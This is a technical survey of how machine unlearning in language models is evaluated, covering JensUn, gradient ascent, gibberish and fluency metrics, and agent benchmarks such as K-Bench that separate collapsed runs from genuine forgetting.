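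UQ has limitations too. It gives both an untouched model and a completely broken one a score of zero, and it weights forgetting and retention equally. Because RD covers only the retain set, UQ may not reflect damage to general writing. With Llama-3.1-8B on the 10% set, JensUn had a UQ of 88.3, the second best of the nine methods Yüce and colleagues compared, but its win rate was 11%. They therefore report MMLU, repetitiveness and win rate alongside UQ.

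### Two opposite results for one method

JensUn trains the model to answer forget questions with "No idea". In place of gradient ascent, it minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions $P$ and the target $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

This divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, at any token. A second divergence of the same kind keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

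JensUn's gradients also start small. If the model gives the target token a probability $q$, the total size of the gradient on the logits is $2(1-q)$ for ordinary training on the refusal and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ for JensUn. At $q = 0.001$ these are about 2.0 and 0.007. As in KL Min, the retain term has zero gradient at the first update, but here the forget term's gradient is also close to zero. On LPF, training towards the same refusal with KL divergence gave a win rate of 36%, compared with 48% for JensUn.

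These arguments make the poor TOFU results surprising. The next table compares the two papers. The FQ and RD values for LPF were calculated from the published scores using the formulas above. RWKU is a benchmark about real public figures, and in both papers the model had to unlearn ten people at once.

| Work | Data | Model | FQ | RD | Repetitiveness score (before) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
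| *Unlearning That Lasts* | LPF | Llama-3.2-3B | 100 | 7 | 625 (637) | 48% |
| *Unlearning That Lasts* | LPF | Llama-3.1-8B | 99 | 10 | 633 (632) | 52% |
| Yüce and colleagues | TOFU 5% | Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 97 | 369 (559) | 25% |
| Yüce and colleagues | TOFU 10% | Llama-3.2-1B | 98 | 15 | 343 (559) | 23.5% |
| Yüce and colleagues | TOFU 5% | Llama-3.1-8B | 99 | 11 | 474 (546) | 29% |
| Yüce and colleagues | TOFU 10% | Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 10 | 236 (546) | 11% |
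| Yüce and colleagues | RWKU | Phi-3 Mini | 85 | 36 | 523 (529) | 46.5% |

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B kept its writing ability on LPF but lost it on TOFU. The two teams also agree about RWKU, where JensUn's own developers measured a win rate of 52%. Their disagreement is about TOFU, which suggests that the data or the training settings are responsible.

LPF answers are a word or a short phrase, while TOFU answers are full sentences, and this difference could matter for a method that teaches a refusal. JensUn repeats "No idea" until it fills the length of the original answer, so on TOFU the model learns to write the phrase many times in a row. If this repetition spread to ordinary instructions, it would lower both the repetitiveness score and the win rate. TOFU's forget and retain questions also have the same style, which would make it easier for the refusal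 to spread from one set to the other. Some spreading occurred even on LPF, where refusals or repeated refusal words made up 0.5% of answers about space missions, a topic close to the Challenger disaster, and 9% of answers on topics close to the Cod Wars. However, long targets aren't always harmful. RWKU's forget texts are whole paragraphs, and training on them didn't ruin the model's writing.

The learning rates also differ. JensUn's developers used $1 \times 10^{-5}$ on LPF and $8 \times 10^{-7}$ on RWKU. Yüce and colleagues used about $4 \times 10^{-5}$ for the 1B model on TOFU and $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$ for the 8B model, but only $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ on RWKU, where the model still wrote well. Both teams' results are consistent with high learning rates causing the damage, though the data changed along with the rate.

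Tuning probably explains why the 1B model lost 97% of its retain score on the 5% set and only 15% on the 10% set. The team chose the settings on the 10% set and reused them on the smaller ones, with a single run for each. Ten epochs are about 125 updates on the 10% set and 62 on the 5% set. On LPF, JensUn's retain accuracy dropped over the first 50 updates and recovered by about the 175th, so the 5% run may have stopped near the bottom of a similar dip. But the 8B model lost only 11% after an equally short run, so the run's length can't be the only cause.

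The selection rule may have excluded a better setting. Yüce and colleagues searched rates from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for JensUn on TOFU, a range that includes the rate that worked on LPF. They chose the rate with the highest score, calculated as extraction strength (the answer-completion measure) on the retain set minus extraction strength on the forget set. That score doesn't measure responses to ordinary instructions, so a rate that forgot slightly less but preserved the model's writing would have scored lower than one that ruined it.

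## Gibberish detectors and fluency judges applied to unlearned models

The repetitiveness score and the win rate leave out replies to questions about the forget set, where nonsense is most likely. Li and colleagues, who described the squeezing effect, published two replies to TOFU questions for which the usual scores looked good even though the unlearning had failed.

### Two misleading low scores

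After gradient ascent (GA) was used to unlearn the 10% forget set, Llama-3.2-1B was asked about the professions of Takashi Nakamura's parents, a mechanic and a florist. It repeated the word "always" over and over. Answer probability, ROUGE-L and the truth-ratio score were all 0.00, which counts as perfect forgetting on each metric.

The second question was about the language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The training answer was "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." After NPO, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." Answer probability fell from 0.98 to 0.06, ROUGE-L from 1.00 to 0.20 and the truth-ratio score from 0.63 to 0.34. The overlap is low because the reply shares only three of the training answer's 13 words, but one of them is "English", the correct answer to the question.

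A model that had never seen the biography might also guess English, so this reply alone doesn't prove a leak. The comparison of NPO's answers with those of a retrained reference model over many questions is stronger evidence.

Li and colleagues therefore had a language model rate each reply from 0 (worst) to 5 (best) on naturalness and similarity. Naturalness is high for fluent, logical text, whatever it is about. Similarity, despite its name, is high when the reply differs in meaning from the original answer. The "always" reply should score low on naturalness and high on similarity, and the reply about English should do the opposite. The two ratings have to stay separate because averaging them could give both replies 2.5.

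### Classifiers, repeated phrases and perplexity

A gibberish classifier is a small model trained on texts that people have labelled by quality. It gives each text a probability for every class, and the usual score is the probability of the "clean" class. Computing this score requires neither a correct answer nor a retrained reference model. But the classifier measures only text quality, so a fluent reply should score well even if it reveals the information meant to be erased or ignores the question.

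A simpler measure detects repetition. A text of $n$ tokens contains $n-3$ overlapping runs of four tokens, called 4-grams, and the score is the share of these that are the most frequent one. The score is 1 for "always" repeated 100 times and about 0.5 for two alternating words. Short texts score higher than long ones even without repetition. For example, nine different tokens make six 4-grams and score 0.17. Like the repetitiveness score, this measure does not detect random words.

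Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = e^{\ell}$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. Li and colleagues list it among the measures of how likely a model is to produce the training answer, and in that use a high value suggests forgetting. To measure fluency, researchers have an undamaged model score the text that the unlearned model wrote, and a low value suggests normal writing.

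Perplexity catches random words but can miss repetition. Suppose an unlearned model outputs "always" 100 times and an undamaged model scores the text. The scoring model gives the first "always" a probability of 0.0001 and, because the pattern is then easy to predict, gives each of the other 99 a probability of 0.99. The average loss is about 0.10 and the perplexity about 1.1, which is lower than for almost any normal sentence.

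In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked three models which book by Edward Patrick Sullivan, another invented author, best shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. The original model gave the correct title, a retrained reference model made up "The X-Ray of Shadows", and a collapsed model wrote "keen keen keen". The original model assigned the three replies log likelihoods of −0.007, −1.00 and −1.50. If these are averages per token, as their size suggests, the perplexities are 1.0, 2.7 and 4.5. The nonsense scores only slightly worse than the reference model's sensible guess.

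Lu and colleagues use this example to criticise gradient ascent itself. An objective that only makes text less likely scores "keen keen keen" better than the reply a retrained model would give.

### Ratings by a language model

A language model can also rate fluency directly. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) did this in *ICU-Bench* for multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They put the details of 1,000 invented people into medical reports and labour contracts, trained two models on them, and then ran 100 deletion requests in a row, each covering seven people.

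The Generation Quality score runs from 0 to 2. The judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, gives 0 for broken, repetitive or garbled text, 1 for text that is understandable but awkward, and 2 for a natural short answer. It is instructed to ignore correctness, completeness, helpfulness and safety, and not to mark an answer down for being short, so an answer that is just a number can earn a 2.

GA scored close to zero from the first batch of ten requests onward. Accuracy on VQAv2, a general test of answering questions about pictures, confirms the collapse. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was 69.3% before unlearning, 69.7% after one request, 23.0% after ten and 0.7% after 20.

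In *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025) use a Meaningful Score, for which a judge model, Qwen-Plus, rates from 0 to 10 whether a reply is coherent, interpretable and well formed. They introduced it because a method can reach a high forgetting rate by producing random strings. Natural refusals and reasonable alternative answers both score well.

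Neither rating measures whether the reply is true, so the original model, before any unlearning, should score near the top. The ratings can be interpreted only alongside a forget score. The averages can also mislead, because a mean Generation Quality of 1 could come from replies that are all slightly awkward or from an even mix of perfect replies and gibberish.

### How often each method writes gibberish

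Lu and colleagues counted gibberish replies to the 10% TOFU forget set, using Llama-2-7B and averaging over three runs. The table shows their counts alongside word overlap.

| Method | Gibberish replies | Forget ROUGE | Retain ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Retrained reference | 0% | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| GA | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SCRUB | 45.25% | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| NPO | 23.58% | 0.29 | 0.32 |
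| SCRN | 10.75% | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| DareU | 4.08% | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| GradDiff | 0% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| "I don't know" training | 0% | 0.03 | 0.80 |

SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. SCRN uses the curvature of the loss. DareU, Lu and colleagues' own method, is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards replies a classifier can't trace back to the owner of the forget data.

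SCRUB, NPO and SCRN have almost the same forget ROUGE, but their gibberish rates range from 11% to 45%. A model with a low gibberish rate can still be considerably damaged. SCRN had the lowest gibberish rate of the three but also the lowest retain ROUGE. GradDiff produced no gibberish but lost a third of its word overlap on the retain set.

Whether GradDiff avoids gibberish also depends on the set-up. When Lu and colleagues added 400 paraphrased forget examples to the retain set, GradDiff's ROUGE fell to 0.003 on the forget set and 0.10 on the retain set. They report no gibberish rate for that test, but these scores are close to those of GA, which produced only gibberish. The result is also evidence against the idea that overlap between the two sets reliably protects a model.

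The percentages need some care because Lu and colleagues report a spread of 0.00 between runs for every method, yet the runs must have differed. With 400 forget questions, three identical runs would give a multiple of 0.25%, and neither 23.58% nor 4.08% is one.

"Gibberish" also covers very different replies. GA repeated single tokens, SCRUB produced fragments of words and punctuation, and NPO wrote normal sentences before repeating "Moreover. It instilled a sense of discipline." DareU's example is a list of invented geology books, most with "KarAChi Karst" in the title. A reader could understand this poor answer, but a yes-or-no count puts it in the same category as GA's output.

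### A better forgetting score with worse text

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, measured forgetting and coherence together while changing one setting. Their method, CLReg, adds a term to an existing unlearning loss. The term acts on the model's representation of a text, which is the list of numbers the model computes inside its layers. Let $f$ be the representation of a forget example, $f^+$ that of a paraphrase and $r$ that of a retain example. For each such trio, the extra loss in one version of the method is

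$$-2\tau \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(f,f^+) - s(f,r)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, and $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Minimising the loss moves forget examples towards their paraphrases and away from retain examples. Separating the two groups first is meant to reduce the unintended damage from unlearning.

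Tang and Khanna added this term to SimNPO with weight $\lambda$. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU and collected replies to all 400 forget questions at each value of $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Unlearning score | Probability of clean text | Share of top 4-gram | Recovery after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.688 | 0.868 | 0.056 | 0.310 |
| 0.3 | 0.766 | 0.887 | 0.076 | 0.212 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.228 | 0.220 |
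| 1 | 0.785 | 0.585 | 0.474 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0.780 | 0.481 | 0.618 | 0.251 |

The unlearning score is highest at $\lambda = 1$, where the most frequent 4-gram makes up nearly half of an average reply. The text is cleanest at $\lambda = 0.3$ according to the classifier, but the repetition measure is slightly worse there than for SimNPO alone. Only one of the two measures therefore supports the claim that CLReg made the text more coherent at that setting.

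The score can reward nonsense because of how it treats forgetting. For each forget measure $m$, Tang and Khanna calculate how far the unlearned model has moved from the original towards the retrained reference:

$$\mathrm{Prog} = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{|m_{\text{unlearned}} - m_{\text{original}}|}{|m_{\text{reference}} - m_{\text{original}}|}\right)$$

If the original model gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.1, an unlearned model scores 1 whether its probability is 0.1 or 0, so there is no penalty for going far past the reference. The unlearning score is the harmonic mean of the combined progress and model utility, and neither part measures the fluency of replies to forget questions.

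Tang and Khanna acknowledge that degenerate text can get a high forget score, but they argue that the gain at $\lambda = 1$ is genuine because it comes with gains on a privacy test and a relearning test, "neither of which incoherent output would produce".

To test relearning, they trained each model again on 40 of the 400 forget examples for 64 steps and measured the fraction of the lost answer probability that came back. At $\lambda = 1$ it was 0.241, compared with 0.310 without CLReg, and it was lower with CLReg in all three training runs. This supports the argument, although a model might also recover the answers more slowly just because it is stuck repeating itself.

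The results at $\lambda = 0.3$ are better evidence of erasure. The score had already gained 0.078 of the eventual 0.097, the text was still readable, and recovery was at its lowest, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the model producing nonsense. From 0.3 to 1, the score gained another 0.019, but the probability of clean text fell from 0.887 to 0.585 and resistance to relearning did not improve, so this further gain could well be an artefact.

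The privacy evidence is weaker. PrivLeak measures how well an attack can detect that the forget texts were in the training data, relative to the same attack on the retrained reference. The target is zero; a negative value means too little forgetting and a positive one means too much. Adding CLReg to SimNPO moved PrivLeak from −62.0 to −3.7 on the 3B model, close to the target. But it went from −48.7 to +55.0 on Llama-3.1-8B and from −90.6 to +88.7 on MUSE's news articles, overshooting zero and ending about as far from it as before.

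Lowering the probability of the forget text can move PrivLeak from negative through zero to positive, so a value near zero may only mean that training stopped as the value was crossing zero. Lowering that probability can also make the model's replies incoherent. The incoherence doesn't cause a good PrivLeak value, but the two can occur together, so a good value doesn't rule out incoherence as the source of the higher score.

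Tang and Khanna keep $\lambda = 1$ as the default and suggest 0.2 to 0.3 where readable replies or privacy matter more. However, over four successive requests on MUSE's news articles, the retain score fell from 0.473 to 0.061 at $\lambda = 0.3$, compared with a drop from 0.423 to 0.410 at $\lambda = 1$.

### Whether nonsense is a failure

Tang and Khanna also searched the replies for standard refusal phrases and found none at any setting. They point out that getting refusals would require training on refusals, since nothing in their objective favours "I don't know" over a loop of repeated words.

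In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) make a model produce nonsense on purpose. They choose a domain to keep, such as medicine, and make the model forget everything else. They argue that nobody can list every harmful request in advance, but the owner of a medical assistant can say what it should be able to do. The model generates varied text, and they train it to move its predictions on that text towards a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. At the same time, they train it on medical instructions in the ordinary way.

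Outside medicine, the raw output is word salad, such as "couldn In not hasn making challenging hours". Users don't see it. The system generates 256 tokens, looks at the model's predictions at 32 random positions and calculates

$$\Delta = \left|\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,U)} - \log V\,\right|$$

$U$ is the uniform distribution, $V$ is the vocabulary size and the bar denotes an average over positions. Since $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,U)$ equals $\log V$ minus the entropy of $P$, this is the model's average entropy. Its maximum for Llama 3.2 is about 11.8. Sasaki and colleagues set the threshold at 5, the entropy of an even choice among about 150 tokens. Above it, the system replaces the output with "I can't answer the instruction." The check suits their method but wouldn't catch every collapse, because a model certain that the next word is "always" has an entropy near zero.

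On OLMo-2-7B, the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded fell from 29.2% to 0.3%. Outside medicine, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71% to 0.4%, a loss the developers of a general assistant couldn't accept. The nonsense also didn't prove that the harmful knowledge was gone. After light training on 400 ordinary instructions, harmful requests succeeded about 40% of the time, and Sasaki and colleagues describe the ability as suppressed.

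Zeng and colleagues instead want the model to refuse explicitly, answering questions about forgotten private data with a clear "I don't know" rather than something illogical or misleading. Refusals can spread to questions the model should answer, as they did with JensUn, and much of Zeng and colleagues' method consists of removing the weight changes that cause this.

Lu and colleagues object to refusals because they reveal who asked for deletion. If a model answers questions about 180 authors and refuses to answer about the other 20, anyone can work out which 20 made a request. They prefer a reply like the reference's invented book title, which looks the same as any other wrong answer. By this argument, nonsense is worse than a refusal because it makes the same 20 people easier to spot.

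A plausible answer about a real patient's diagnosis would be a false statement about a real person if the model were guessing. This drawback doesn't show up in TOFU, where the writers are fictional. For private data, a refusal therefore seems safer, unless the deletion request itself has to stay secret. For weapons knowledge, where secrecy about the deletion hardly matters, a refusal is also easier to understand than word salad. Sasaki and colleagues replace the nonsense with a fixed message, which gives users of a hosted service the same result as a refusal, but anyone who downloads the weights can skip the filter.

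### Prompts that show how far the nonsense spreads

If an unlearned model answers forget-set questions with nonsense, other prompts are needed to tell whether it writes nonsense about everything, since its replies to the forget questions can look the same either way. If it does, its low forget score is not evidence about the chosen knowledge. If the nonsense is limited to the forget set, the score at least reflects something specific to that material, though the knowledge may be suppressed rather than erased.

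ICU-Bench has examples of both. The table gives mean Generation Quality on forget prompts, then on retain prompts. MANU switches off neurons linked to the forget set, and MMUnlearner is designed for multimodal models.

| Method | After 10 requests | After 50 requests | After 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL Min | 0.47 / 1.99 | 0.22 / 1.80 | 0.74 / 1.72 |
| GradDiff | 1.46 / 1.50 | 1.00 / 1.30 | 0.13 / 1.04 |
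| MANU | 1.60 / 1.70 | 0.13 / 0.03 | 0.10 / 0.14 |
| MMUnlearner | 1.87 / 1.85 | 1.82 / 1.85 | 1.87 / 1.88 |

KL Min wrote poorly about people in the forget set but fluently about others throughout. MANU's output had collapsed for both groups by the fiftieth request. At that point, the two methods look about equally bad on forget prompts alone. GradDiff got worse on both kinds of prompt, but much more on the forget set, where it averaged 0.90 over all ten batches but ended at 0.13.

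Fluent replies to retain prompts aren't necessarily correct. On Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the study's two models, KL Min's accuracy on retained multiple-choice questions fell from roughly 90% before unlearning to below 14% after 50 unlearning requests. The fluency scores may come from the study's other model, so the two results don't necessarily describe the same replies, but a fluency rating couldn't detect such a loss on either model.

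Zeng and colleagues average the Meaningful Score over all test replies, from the forget and retain sets together, so the average doesn't show how a model did on each set. With 5% of the data in the forget set and the same number of questions per person, a model that scored 0 on every forget reply and 10 on every other reply would average 9.5.

Their benchmark includes a useful control. For each picture of an invented person, it has questions about private facts and about visible details, such as the person's appearance. If the model answers the questions about visible details normally, then asking about the private facts is what triggers the nonsense. If it fails on both, the picture alone is enough to trigger it, and retain prompts with other pictures wouldn't reveal this. A text-only version could ask the model to translate a sentence that contains a forgotten author's name.

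Zeng and colleagues also reword their test questions, which shows whether a model reacts to the subject or only to the phrasing used during unlearning. If a model repeats itself endlessly on the original question but answers a paraphrase correctly, it has only learned to avoid the original wording.

The broadest control is a set of unrelated tasks that require written output. Tang and Khanna ran 13 such tasks and multiple-choice tests on their 3B model at $\lambda = 1$, the setting that produced so much repetition on the forget set. The largest drop was on 164 programming problems, from 45.1% to 41.5%, a difference within the range of chance. Mathematics and instruction-following scores hardly changed. This is good evidence that CLReg caused nonsense only on the forget set, but the comparison is with SimNPO alone, so it would not show any damage SimNPO had already done.

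## Unlearned models run as agents, with failed runs counted

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it can call a tool, such as a search engine, and read the result. The software that runs the agent requires a fixed format for every step, so a model that still writes fluent text can fail as an agent if it gets the format wrong. A failed run often reveals none of the knowledge that was meant to be erased, so a broken agent can look like one that has forgotten it.

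Researchers at AI safety institutes in Singapore and South Korea faced this problem when they tested whether agents leak private data during routine work. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) count a safety check as untested if the agent never reached the step where it could have leaked something, and they track how often that happens. Similarly, *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) runs unlearned models as agents and counts failed runs as well as leaks.

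### Five thousand invented people

A program generated profiles of 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, an address, an occupation and an employer. The forget set contains 1,000 of these people and the retain set contains the other 4,000. Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B on all the profiles, applied an unlearning method, and ran each resulting model as an agent with three lookup tools and at most six steps. Each test has 200 questions about people in the forget set and 200 about people in the retain set.

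The tools hold no records of the people in the forget set, so anything the agent reveals about them must come from its weights. With other tools, an agent can often look up what its model has lost. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, used NPO to make a Qwen model unlearn facts about public figures. The unlearned model scored 44.6 on the forget questions without tools and 68.6 with them. This increase is not evidence that the facts were still in the weights.

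K-Bench counts a leak anywhere in the agent's visible output, including its written reasoning, tool calls and closing summary. Before unlearning, Llama's output revealed the secret on 68% of forget questions. Counting only the final answers would have given 15%.

### From failed runs to a verdict

A run fails if it ends without a well-formed final answer, for example because the software can't read the output or the agent uses up its six steps. The *degeneration rate* is the share of runs that fail. If it reaches 50% on either the forget or the retain questions, Yu and colleagues record *terminal collapse*.

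They also grade each leak. For every question, they find the part of the output that contains the most of the secret and record what share of the secret's tokens is there. An output with half the tokens of an address scores 0.5. The average over all questions is the leakage score, and the K-Score combines it with two measures of damage:

$$K = (1-L_f)\,\max(0,\,1-|\Delta_r|)\,\max(0,\,1-\Delta_d)$$

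Here $L_f$ is the leakage score on forget questions. $\Delta_r$ is the change in the leakage score on retain questions, where the agent should reveal the answer. $\Delta_d$ is the increase in the degeneration rate on forget questions, or zero if the rate fell. Both changes are relative to the same agent before unlearning. A perfect result scores 1.

For example, before Mistral was unlearned with GradDiff, none of the 200 forget runs failed and the leakage score was 0.514. Afterwards, 145 runs failed, a rate of 0.725, and leakage was 0.057. The leakage factor is therefore 0.943 and the failure factor 0.275, which multiply to 0.259. The published K-Score is 0.251, so the retain factor must be about 0.97, meaning leakage on retain questions changed by only about 0.03.

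This result counts as terminal collapse because 72.5% is above the 50% threshold. The K-Score also supports this classification, since Mistral scored 0.486 before unlearning. On leakage alone, GradDiff would have done better than the retrained reference, which scored 0.077.

Yu and colleagues rank methods by leakage alone, but only among those that pass an eligibility gate. To pass, a method must keep at least 80% of the correct retain answers the agent gave before unlearning, raise the rate of failed runs by no more than 20 percentage points, and avoid terminal collapse.

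### An adapter that hid every secret

A control experiment by Yu and colleagues shows why failed runs need counting. They trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, only on the biographies of other people, so it never saw the secrets. They then put the secrets in the prompt, in a searchable collection of texts, or in a database, so that the agent could read them without having memorised anything.

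Without the adapter, Llama revealed the secret on 22% of questions when it was in the prompt, 60% when it was in the texts and 86% when it was in the database. With the adapter, Llama never revealed the secret in any part of its output.

The agent had stopped working, and in 92.8% of the 1,800 runs the software couldn't parse the model's output. The adapter's training on plain questions and answers had overridden the instructions for acting as an agent, so the model skipped its reasoning and tool calls and typically wrote "A:" followed by a short answer. The secrets were still in the prompt, the texts and the database, where no change to the weights could have removed them, so the zero result reflected only the agent's failure.

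About 130 runs did not end in a parsing error, yet none of them revealed a secret, though some should have at the usual leak rates. Perhaps they failed in another way, such as running out of steps.

A model can lose the format without losing the ability. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) describes a similar failure in Goedel Prover, whose rate of correctly formed tool calls dropped to 0% after heavy training on mathematical proofs. As few as 100 example agent runs were enough to restore correctly formed calls.

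### Gradient ascent and GradDiff as agents

Yu and colleagues compared five standard unlearning methods on all three models, giving each method the same amount of training. The table shows leakage scores and failed runs on the forget questions.

| Method | Llama: leakage | Llama: failed | Mistral: leakage | Mistral: failed | Qwen: leakage | Qwen: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 46% | 0.51 | 0% | 0.77 | 37% |
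| GA | 0.00 | 100% | 0.00 | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 94% | 0.06 | 73% | 0.00 | 100% |
| NPO | 0.39 | 31% | 0.11 | 55% | 0.50 | 10% |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.59 | 45% | 0.36 | 0% | 0.77 | 33% |
| "I don't know" training | 0.07 | 98% | 0.15 | 45% | 0.29 | 9% |
| Retrained reference | 0.07 | 63% | 0.08 | 0% | 0.07 | 6% |

GA and GradDiff collapsed on every model. On Llama their K-Scores were 0.09 and 0.11, down from 0.23 before unlearning. Failed runs can also leak. Every GA run on Qwen failed, but the leakage score was still 0.23.

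After GradDiff on Llama, only about 12 of the 200 forget runs finished. Even if none of those 12 leaked, the true leak rate among working runs could still be as high as 22% (95% confidence). The low leakage score is therefore weak evidence about what a working agent would reveal.

Asking the model multiple-choice questions directly gives better evidence. Llama picked the right answer 59% of the time after GA and 61% after GradDiff, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had kept some of the knowledge. After "I don't know" training it was right 95% of the time, although the agent had leaked almost nothing. The retrained reference scored only 11%, perhaps because it had learned some of the wrong options as facts about other people.

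On Mistral, GA scored exactly 25%. That could mean the knowledge was gone, but the model's utility was also zero, so the model may have been too damaged to choose an answer.

None of the five methods matched the retrained reference. TOFU's statistical test rejected all of them, with p-values below 0.001. The best K-Scores were 0.445 for NPO on Llama (reference 0.669), 0.566 for NPO with the KL penalty on Mistral (reference 0.871) and 0.700 for "I don't know" training on Qwen (reference 0.927).

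### KL minimisation in another agent test

K-Bench includes NPO with a KL penalty but not KL Min. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* tests KL Min on models run as agents. The models unlearned TOFU's 5% forget set and had a search tool that covers a fixed set of local pages.

With this tool, Qwen3-8B often returned nothing. After KL Min, 24.5% of its replies to forget questions and 23.6% of its replies to retain questions were empty. After GradDiff, the figures were 58.0% and 52.9%. For word overlap with the correct answers, KL Min scored 14.9 out of 100 on the forget set and 18.7 on the retain set. GradDiff scored 4.1 and 5.3. The agents failed about as often on material they were meant to keep, so the low forget scores are not evidence of selective forgetting.

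The study did not run the original models with the tool, so it is unclear how many of the empty replies unlearning caused. Counting empty replies can also miss damage. Llama-3.1-8B never returned an empty reply in this test, but its retain score after KL Min was 50.4 without the tool and only 24.8 with it.

When the Qwen agent also had saved notes, KL Min's empty replies to forget questions almost disappeared, and its forget score rose to 36.9. The increase may only mean that the model had started answering again, since on TOFU a fluent wrong answer shares many words with the right one. The study interprets such increases as a sign that memory restored access to the forgotten facts, but according to its own diagram, neither the notes nor the pages ever contained those facts.

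### Twenty published methods

Yu and colleagues then ran 20 published methods, most of which change the weights, on all three models. The list includes two methods closely related to plain GA, GradDiff and KL Min, but not those three themselves. WGA is a weighted form of gradient ascent, and LLMU combines ascent with random answers and a KL penalty. The table gives K-Scores for some of the 20.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
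|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.210 | 0.486 | 0.231 |
| FLAT | 0.763 | collapse | collapse |
| RMU | collapse | 0.726 | 0.530 |
| LoKU | collapse | collapse | 0.743 |
| WGA | collapse | 0.722 | 0.513 |
| LLMU | collapse | 0.203 | 0.223 |
| ELM | 0.300 | 0.266 | 0.708 |
| SimNPO | collapse | collapse | collapse |

FLAT trains the model to refuse, RMU disrupts its internal representations of the forget text, LoKU replaces gradient ascent with a bounded loss, and ELM erases a concept with a small change to the weights.

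Of the 60 combinations of 20 methods and three models, 32 ended in terminal collapse: 16 on Llama, 11 on Mistral and five on Qwen. In half of the 32, every run failed.

Another 17 combinations passed the eligibility gate, and all of them still leaked. The lowest leakage score was 0.247, for LoKU on Qwen, compared with about 0.07 for the retrained references. On Mistral, five of the six methods that passed leaked *more* than the model had before unlearning. LLMU, for example, raised the leakage score from 0.514 to 0.731. These five methods also raised the number of correct retain answers, so the extra training may have made the agent better at recalling everyone. The gate checks only for damage, so a method that does nothing would pass it.

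The remaining 11 combinations avoided collapse but failed the gate. Only one, SKU on Mistral, exceeded the limit on added failures, so the other ten must have lost too many retain answers.

FLAT on Llama is the most interesting of these 11. In a repeat run, its leakage score was 0.012 and only 3% of its forget runs failed. Rewording the questions made little difference. However, it kept only 73% of the retain answers. In one test it gave plausible but wrong details, as a model without the knowledge would, but a model trained to hide the knowledge might do the same.

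Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the 20 methods demonstrably removed the secrets. Where a method leaked, the leak is direct evidence that knowledge remained. The conclusion is weaker for FLAT and the collapsed models, because the test can't establish whether the knowledge is still there.

### How much the failure count can show

The degeneration rate includes incoherent text, blanket refusals and sensible answers in the wrong format, so "terminal collapse" covers more than garbled or empty text. Nemotron-3-Nano, which had not undergone unlearning, failed 88% of its runs when the secrets were in its prompt, mostly because it answered without the required marker. It also leaked the secret on 88.5% of the questions. A text-quality rating would separate readable answers like these from gibberish.

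The failure rate also depends on wording. Before any unlearning, the Llama agent failed 50.5% of its forget runs with the standard phrasing and 29.0% with a paraphrase, while its leakage score stayed at 0.79. Qwen's failure rate rose from 32.5% to 67.0% with the paraphrase, and Mistral had no failures under either phrasing.

This makes the 50% threshold hard to interpret for Llama, which was already above it before unlearning. Yu and colleagues exempt the original model from the "collapsed" label but not the unlearned ones. LLMU gets the label even though it added only 2.5 percentage points of failures. A corrected version of UNDIAL, which lowers the forget token's logit by a fixed amount, gets it too. It failed 87 of 200 forget runs and 116 of 200 retain runs, so the retain questions alone put it over the threshold. The retrained reference for Llama would also get the label, since it failed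 63% of its forget runs. Perhaps it kept searching for people it had never learned about until it ran out of steps.

The K-Score avoids a fixed threshold but depends on how the model performed before unlearning. In the five-method comparison, Llama failed 46% of runs before unlearning, so a Llama agent that fails every run afterwards still gets a failure factor of 0.46, while a Mistral agent that fails every run gets zero. GA therefore scored 0.093 on Llama and 0.000 on Mistral, though it broke both completely. The formula also penalises any change in retain leakage, including an improvement.

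A method can also get a high K-Score without removing any knowledge. The best results on Mistral and Qwen, 0.911 and 0.920, came from embedding-corrupted prompts, a method that scrambles the person's name before the model processes the question. It doesn't change the weights, so the model still contains all the secrets. In this test, the method also had an exact list of the people to protect, but a real system would have to use an imperfect detector instead.

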